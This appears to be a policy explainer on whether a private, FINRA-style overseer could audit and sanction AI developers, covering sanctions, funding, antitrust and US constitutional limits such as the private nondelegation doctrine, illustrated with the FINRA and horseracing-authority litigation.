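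Developers also have a fair objection to unlimited access, because every evaluator who holds their secrets is another target for spies and thieves. METR (2026) reports two security incidents in the first half of the year. In the first, thieves stole a key to publicly available models and used METR's credits. Other attackers later probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes neither group got anything sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. A law that gave auditors more access would also need to set security standards for them.

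Even an auditor with a strong right of access would still mostly see records the developer made. Peregrine's forged bank statements fooled its overseer until the overseer got balances directly from the banks. In AI, the nearest equivalent to a bank is a company that rents out computing power. It could confirm how much a developer had used without relying on the developer's records, but it probably couldn't tell how much of that went to safety research. The check also wouldn't be independent for Google, which runs its own data centers.

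## Could a private overseer punish an AI developer, and would US courts allow it?

An overseer that AI developers join voluntarily could embarrass a developer or take away its certificate, but it could do little to one that was willing to leave. It would need a law behind it to block a model's release or force a developer out of the market. American courts let a private body help enforce a law if a federal agency stays in control, but appeals courts disagree about how much control is enough. In August 2026 the US government asked the Supreme Court to settle that question in a case about horse racing.

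### What an overseer could do to a developer

| Sanction | Power it needs | Could a voluntary body impose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | A right to publish findings | Yes, unless the developer can veto publication |
| Loss of certification | Control of the certificate | Yes, but it hurts only if customers, insurers or governments care |
| Extra testing or monitoring | Access to models, records and staff | Only while the developer cooperates |
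| Fine | A law, or a contract signed in advance | Only if the developer has agreed to pay |
| Delay or withdrawal of a model | Legal authority over releases | It can ask, and the developer can refuse |
| Bar on an individual | A law that reserves certain jobs for license holders | Only if developers agree to hire nobody else |
| Exclusion from the market | A law that makes membership or certification a condition of doing business | No |

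A contract could in theory give a voluntary body most of these powers. But TrustArc told its supervisors that no commercial company would sign a contract that allowed fines, and a developer that did sign could leave before the next dispute.

Government purchasing could make a certificate more valuable. Thomas suggests that, until Congress passes a law, the president could require developers that sell to federal agencies to follow standards approved by CAISI, the government's AI testing office. A developer that broke them would risk losing those sales, though this would matter little to a developer with few government customers.

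Punishing individuals may be more practical than expelling a company. FINRA already bars people much more often than it expels firms. Expelling one of a handful of AI developers would disrupt all its customers, so an overseer would probably hesitate to do it. Thomas suggests that the overseer could require the safety officers who sign off on a developer's tests to hold a license. An officer who signed a false report could then lose the license. The danger is that the officer takes the blame for the chief executive's decision.

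A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers by switching it off, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. An overseer therefore has to act before a downloadable model is released.

### What a fine would cost

The table shows how heavy the $26 million fine that FINRA imposed on two Robinhood companies in 2025 would be for AI developers of three sizes. The smallest has $500 million in revenue, the threshold in Illinois's SB 315, and the other two sizes are illustrative.

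| Developer's annual revenue | Fine as a share of revenue | Time needed to earn $26 million |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 5.2% | 19 days |
| $5 billion | 0.5% | 2 days |
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 11 hours |

A fine of 5% would cost the largest of these developers $1 billion. By comparison, FINRA's fines and confiscated profits in 2025 came to about 0.01% of the brokerage industry's revenue, so its real power over a firm is the power to expel it.

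Delay could cost an AI developer much more than a fine of this size. If a new model would supply a quarter of the $20 billion, each month of delay would cost about $417 million in sales, or 16 times the fine, unless customers waited for the model. That makes delay a stronger deterrent, but a mistaken delay would also do more damage than a mistaken fine.

### Three funders or 3,200

If three developers split an overseer's $90 million budget equally and one leaves, the overseer loses $30 million. To replace it, the other two would each have to raise their payments from $30 million to $45 million.

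If FINRA's 3,200 or so member firms split the same budget equally, losing one would cost the overseer about $28,000, or 0.03% of its budget. The others could make up the loss by paying about $9 more each. FINRA's fees actually rise with a firm's revenue, so losing one of its largest members would cost it more than this. But a firm can stop paying only by giving up its brokerage business.

Having so few members also makes it hard to find neutral judges. If each of the three developers has one vote and the accused doesn't vote, two competitors decide the case. They may be too harsh because delaying a rival's model helps their own sales, or too lenient because either could be the next one accused. If the accused does vote, it needs only one other vote to win. FINRA can choose panelists from thousands of firms, many of which have no particular interest in the result.

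### How much the proposed remedies would help

Compulsory membership would stop a developer from leaving, but not from fighting the overseer in other ways. Churchill Downs, which owns the Kentucky Derby, has to deal with the private authority that Congress put in charge of safety and doping in thoroughbred racing. It sued over the authority's fees after being billed roughly $2 million. *Off to the Races* (2026), by the law firm FBT Gibbons, reports that a federal court ruled in April 2026 that the authority's formula, which tied fees to prize money, was arbitrary. The authority has since switched to charging for each horse's start in a race. *Churchill Downs Asks the FTC to Investigate Horse Racing's Own Regulator* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the company also asked the FTC to review the authority's governance, transparency and technology controls.

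These challenges may well have merit, and an overseer needs somebody to check it. But a large AI developer could afford to bring many more, and answering them would use up the overseer's time and money.

An independent majority on the board would help with the voting problem. If the board had three industry members and five independents, and the accused developer's member didn't vote, its rivals would cast only two of the seven votes. Thomas also wants the developers to elect industry members as a group, so that no company owns a seat, although each founding developer might need its own seat at first.

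Thomas's rule that the industry members must also approve each new independent member removes some of that protection. The rule would produce independent members whom the industry respects, but with three industry members, any two could block a candidate they expected to be strict.

Thomas's charge on computing addresses the funding problem most directly, because a developer that left would still have to pay. But the charge wouldn't affect votes and, like compulsory membership, it would require a law.

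### When competitors agree to hold back

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Agreeing on a common way to test whether a model can help design a biological weapon carries little legal risk, because each developer still decides what to sell. An agreement not to release any model above a certain ability until next year is riskier, because it limits what customers can buy, as a cartel does. An agreement to cut off an uncertified rival's computing supply could look like a boycott.

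Good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI developers that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

Thomas proposes that Congress exempt safety coordination from antitrust law. Until then, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government organize industry for national defense. That agreement would carry its own antitrust exemption. The planned Standards Authority has no government backing, so it couldn't count on such an exemption.

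An antitrust exemption also removes a check on collusion. The Nasdaq dealers kept spreads wide while their own association policed them, and the Justice Department used antitrust law against them. A narrow exemption could cover safety limits that a public agency had approved and exclude prices, customers and ordinary product plans.

### The private nondelegation doctrine

The private nondelegation doctrine bars the US government from giving a private body government power without supervising how the body uses it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the doctrine to two Supreme Court cases about coal. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their workers set wages and hours for everyone in their district. The Court objected that private companies were regulating their competitors, whose interests might conflict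 with theirs.

In 1940 the Court upheld a revised law. Boards of coal producers could propose minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The producers had similar expertise and conflicts of interest under both laws, but under the revised law a public body made the decision.

A court assessing a private overseer has to work through several questions:

1. Does the overseer use government power? A body that only publishes advice, or that firms are free to ignore, probably doesn't.
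2. Is it really private? The Court has treated Amtrak, the passenger railroad, as part of the government because Congress created it, gave it public goals and kept control of its board.
3. Does a federal agency have the final say over its rules?
4. Does the agency also control how it investigates and punishes?

In 2025, the Supreme Court made it easier to defend a private body's role in making rules. In a case about telephone subsidies, it approved the use of a nonprofit that estimates costs for the Federal Communications Commission. Challengers argued that the commission rubber-stamped the estimates. The Court said it was enough that the estimates "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given".

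An AI overseer's rules could therefore pass this test even if its supervising agency understood very little about them, since the doctrine concerns who has the power to decide and doesn't guarantee good supervision. Whether the overseer could punish developers is a harder question, and courts have split on the issue of punishment.

### Alpine Securities against FINRA

Until recently the doctrine had little practical effect. *D.C. Circuit Grants Injunction in Constitutional Challenge to Private Regulator* (2024), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, describes it as all but dead among judges and scholars. Alpine Securities, the Utah broker whose disciplinary case was discussed earlier, helped revive it. FINRA had begun a fast-track proceeding that could have expelled the firm before the SEC reviewed the case. In July 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., temporarily blocked the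 proceeding.

On November 22, 2024, the court ruled 2–1 for Alpine. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues* (2025) reports that the judges thought expelling a firm before the SEC could review the decision would probably violate the doctrine. A later victory at the SEC might come too late to save the firm.

The ruling was narrow and preliminary. It let the fast-track proceeding continue as long as Alpine could get SEC review before expulsion. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire*, the majority noted twice that FINRA wasn't enforcing a federal law or SEC regulation in that proceeding, which suggests that enforcing one could raise a bigger problem. Judge Justin Walker would have blocked the whole proceeding because he thought FINRA used government power without enough supervision throughout. The Supreme Court declined to hear the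 case in 2025.

An AI overseer that could take a model off the market would face the same objection. Its order might not destroy the company, but even a few months off the market can take up most of a model's commercial life. A law could meet the objection by delaying the order until an agency had reviewed it, but a dangerous model would stay in use during the review.

### The horseracing cases

In 2020, Congress created a national system for policing thoroughbred racing and modeled it on the regulation of brokers. The private Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority proposes rules on doping and track safety, investigates breaches and punishes offenders. The FTC supervises it. Horse owners, trainers and some states have challenged the law ever since.

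| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Fifth Circuit appeals court | Struck down the law because the FTC couldn't rewrite the authority's rules |
| December 2022 | Congress | Gave the FTC power to cancel, add to and change the rules |
| June 2025 | Supreme Court | Told the appeals courts to reconsider in light of the telephone case |
| December 17, 2025 | Sixth Circuit appeals court | Upheld the amended law, including its enforcement provisions |
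| June 11, 2026 | Fifth Circuit | Struck down the enforcement provisions |
| August 2026 | US government and the authority | Asked the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit's ruling |

The amendment settled the dispute over rulemaking. FBT Gibbons reports that all three appeals courts to consider the amended system have accepted it. The courts disagree about enforcement. The Eighth Circuit upheld the enforcement provisions in 2024 but hadn't ruled again by July 2026.

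The Fifth Circuit objected that the authority could investigate, search, fine and sue without asking the FTC first. The FTC could reverse a punishment afterwards, but the punishment took effect immediately unless the FTC suspended it. The court also thought some people would settle to avoid risking a worse outcome, so the FTC might never review their cases.

In *State of Oklahoma v. United States*, the Sixth Circuit thought the FTC had enough control because it could use its power over the rules to limit investigations or make the authority get FTC permission before bringing a case. The challengers had also attacked the law as a whole, so they had to show that it would be invalid in every situation. The court left room for people to challenge particular punishments later.

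*Brief for the Federal Respondents*, by the government's lawyers (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a jockey accused of whipping a horse too often. The authority watches a video of the race and punishes the jockey. An FTC judge can then watch the same video and decide the case from scratch, in which case the authority has only made a recommendation.

This example is harder to apply to AI, because a finding that a model is too dangerous to release may rest on weeks of testing, confidential records and disputed judgments about what the model could do. A supervising agency would need its own experts and access to repeat that work. Without them, it would have to rely on the private overseer's evidence, even if its review were nominally a fresh one.

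As of September 8, 2026, the Supreme Court had not decided whether to take the horseracing cases, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold, so the authority still operates in most of the country.

Even the Fifth Circuit's reasoning could allow a body that closely copies FINRA. The court noted that the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, cancel its registration and remove its directors, while the FTC has no such powers over the horseracing authority. Thomas's AI overseer would have a supervisor that could enforce the rules directly and punish the overseer for neglecting them. But only the overseer's board could remove its members, which would protect them from politicians and weaken the legal comparison with FINRA.

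### The 2026 argument over a FINRA for AI

In *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, sees a serious argument for giving private experts substantial authority, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). The usual reasons are expertise and speed, but other countries may also accept an independent evaluator's results more readily than the US government's. Frazier considers the argument incomplete, however, because self-regulation has failed repeatedly and its supporters may underestimate the constitutional barriers.

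The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for free enterprise, thinks those barriers can't be overcome. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president, a court or a department head must appoint anyone who holds a continuing office and uses significant federal power. FINRA's examiners and rule writers aren't appointed this way. If Morgan is right, closer SEC supervision wouldn't make FINRA constitutional, and an AI overseer with similar powers would be unconstitutional for the same reason.

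One reply is that the Appointments Clause mostly concerns government positions, and FINRA is a private company. That reply works only if courts keep treating FINRA as private. The more Congress controls an AI overseer's board, budget and mission, the more the overseer resembles Amtrak rather than a private company, and its leaders might then need to be appointed as the clause requires.

FINRA also argued in the Alpine case that private enforcement has deep roots in the United States and that Alpine's theory would cripple dozens of other bodies, according to Bloomberg Law's *FINRA Defends Self-Regulatory Model as Dating to Founding of US* (2023). These arguments give judges a practical reason to leave FINRA alone, but they would help a new AI overseer much less because no market depends on it yet.

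Fines could also conflict with the right to a jury trial. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the SEC seeks civil penalties. Ryan (2026), in *Quasi-Governmental Prosecution After Jarkesy*, objects that FINRA and the horseracing authority deprive people of jury trials too. Defenders can answer that members agreed to the private process when they joined. That argument is weaker if members had to join to stay in business, and courts are still considering it in the horseracing cases.

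The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects to putting so many functions in one private body. Cato would let private groups develop tests and audit developers, but a government agency would have to either order any suspension, fine or exclusion itself or promptly review the penalty before it took effect. Cato also proposes several specialized overseers. One for cybersecurity might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks might answer to the health department.

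Dividing the work this way would be easier to defend constitutionally, since the private bodies would have less power. But the same general-purpose model can raise both cyber and biological risks, so its developer would answer to several overseers, all competing for the same few experts. Cato acknowledges that developers might look for the most lenient overseer, and wants common minimum standards to limit this.

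### Control or independence

More government control makes a private overseer easier to defend in court, but it also makes the overseer less independent of politicians. Cato finds this pattern in the history of finance. In the 1930s, the SEC's chairman, William Douglas, wanted the government to keep its power in reserve. In 1975, after self-regulation had fallen short, Congress gave the SEC more power to change private rules and review punishments. Cato warns that an AI overseer could also come under more government control and end up with the delays it was supposed to avoid.

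The political risk has grown because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, as Thomas notes. If an agency can rewrite an overseer's rules, reverse its punishments and dismiss its board, a president can use the agency to protect a favored developer or punish a critic. But if the agency lacks those powers, a court may find that the overseer is using government power without supervision.

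Thomas would limit the agency's edits to certain subjects, require it to give reasons and let courts settle disputes. These limits would make interference more visible and sometimes reversible. They wouldn't help much if the agency declined to act against a developer, because the overseer would depend on the agency for suspensions and large fines.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* avoids the nondelegation problem by letting only the government impose binding consequences. In an emergency, senior officials could immediately halt a model's development or recall the model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This leaves enforcement under political control and relies on judges to limit abuse.

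Giving the power to the government doesn't remove every constitutional objection. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that restricting the open release of a model would be a prior restraint, meaning a limit on speech before it occurs. US courts are very suspicious of such limits, so an agency that blocked a release might also have to defend its order under the First Amendment.

### Outside the United States

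The private nondelegation doctrine applies only in the United States, so it doesn't affect the private bodies that police privacy codes and drug advertising in Europe. Other countries have their own rules on fair procedure and on agreements between competitors. They would also face the practical problem of overseeing a few very rich companies, most of them based abroad. An American court ruling could still affect them if they planned to rely on an American overseer's tests instead of doing their own.
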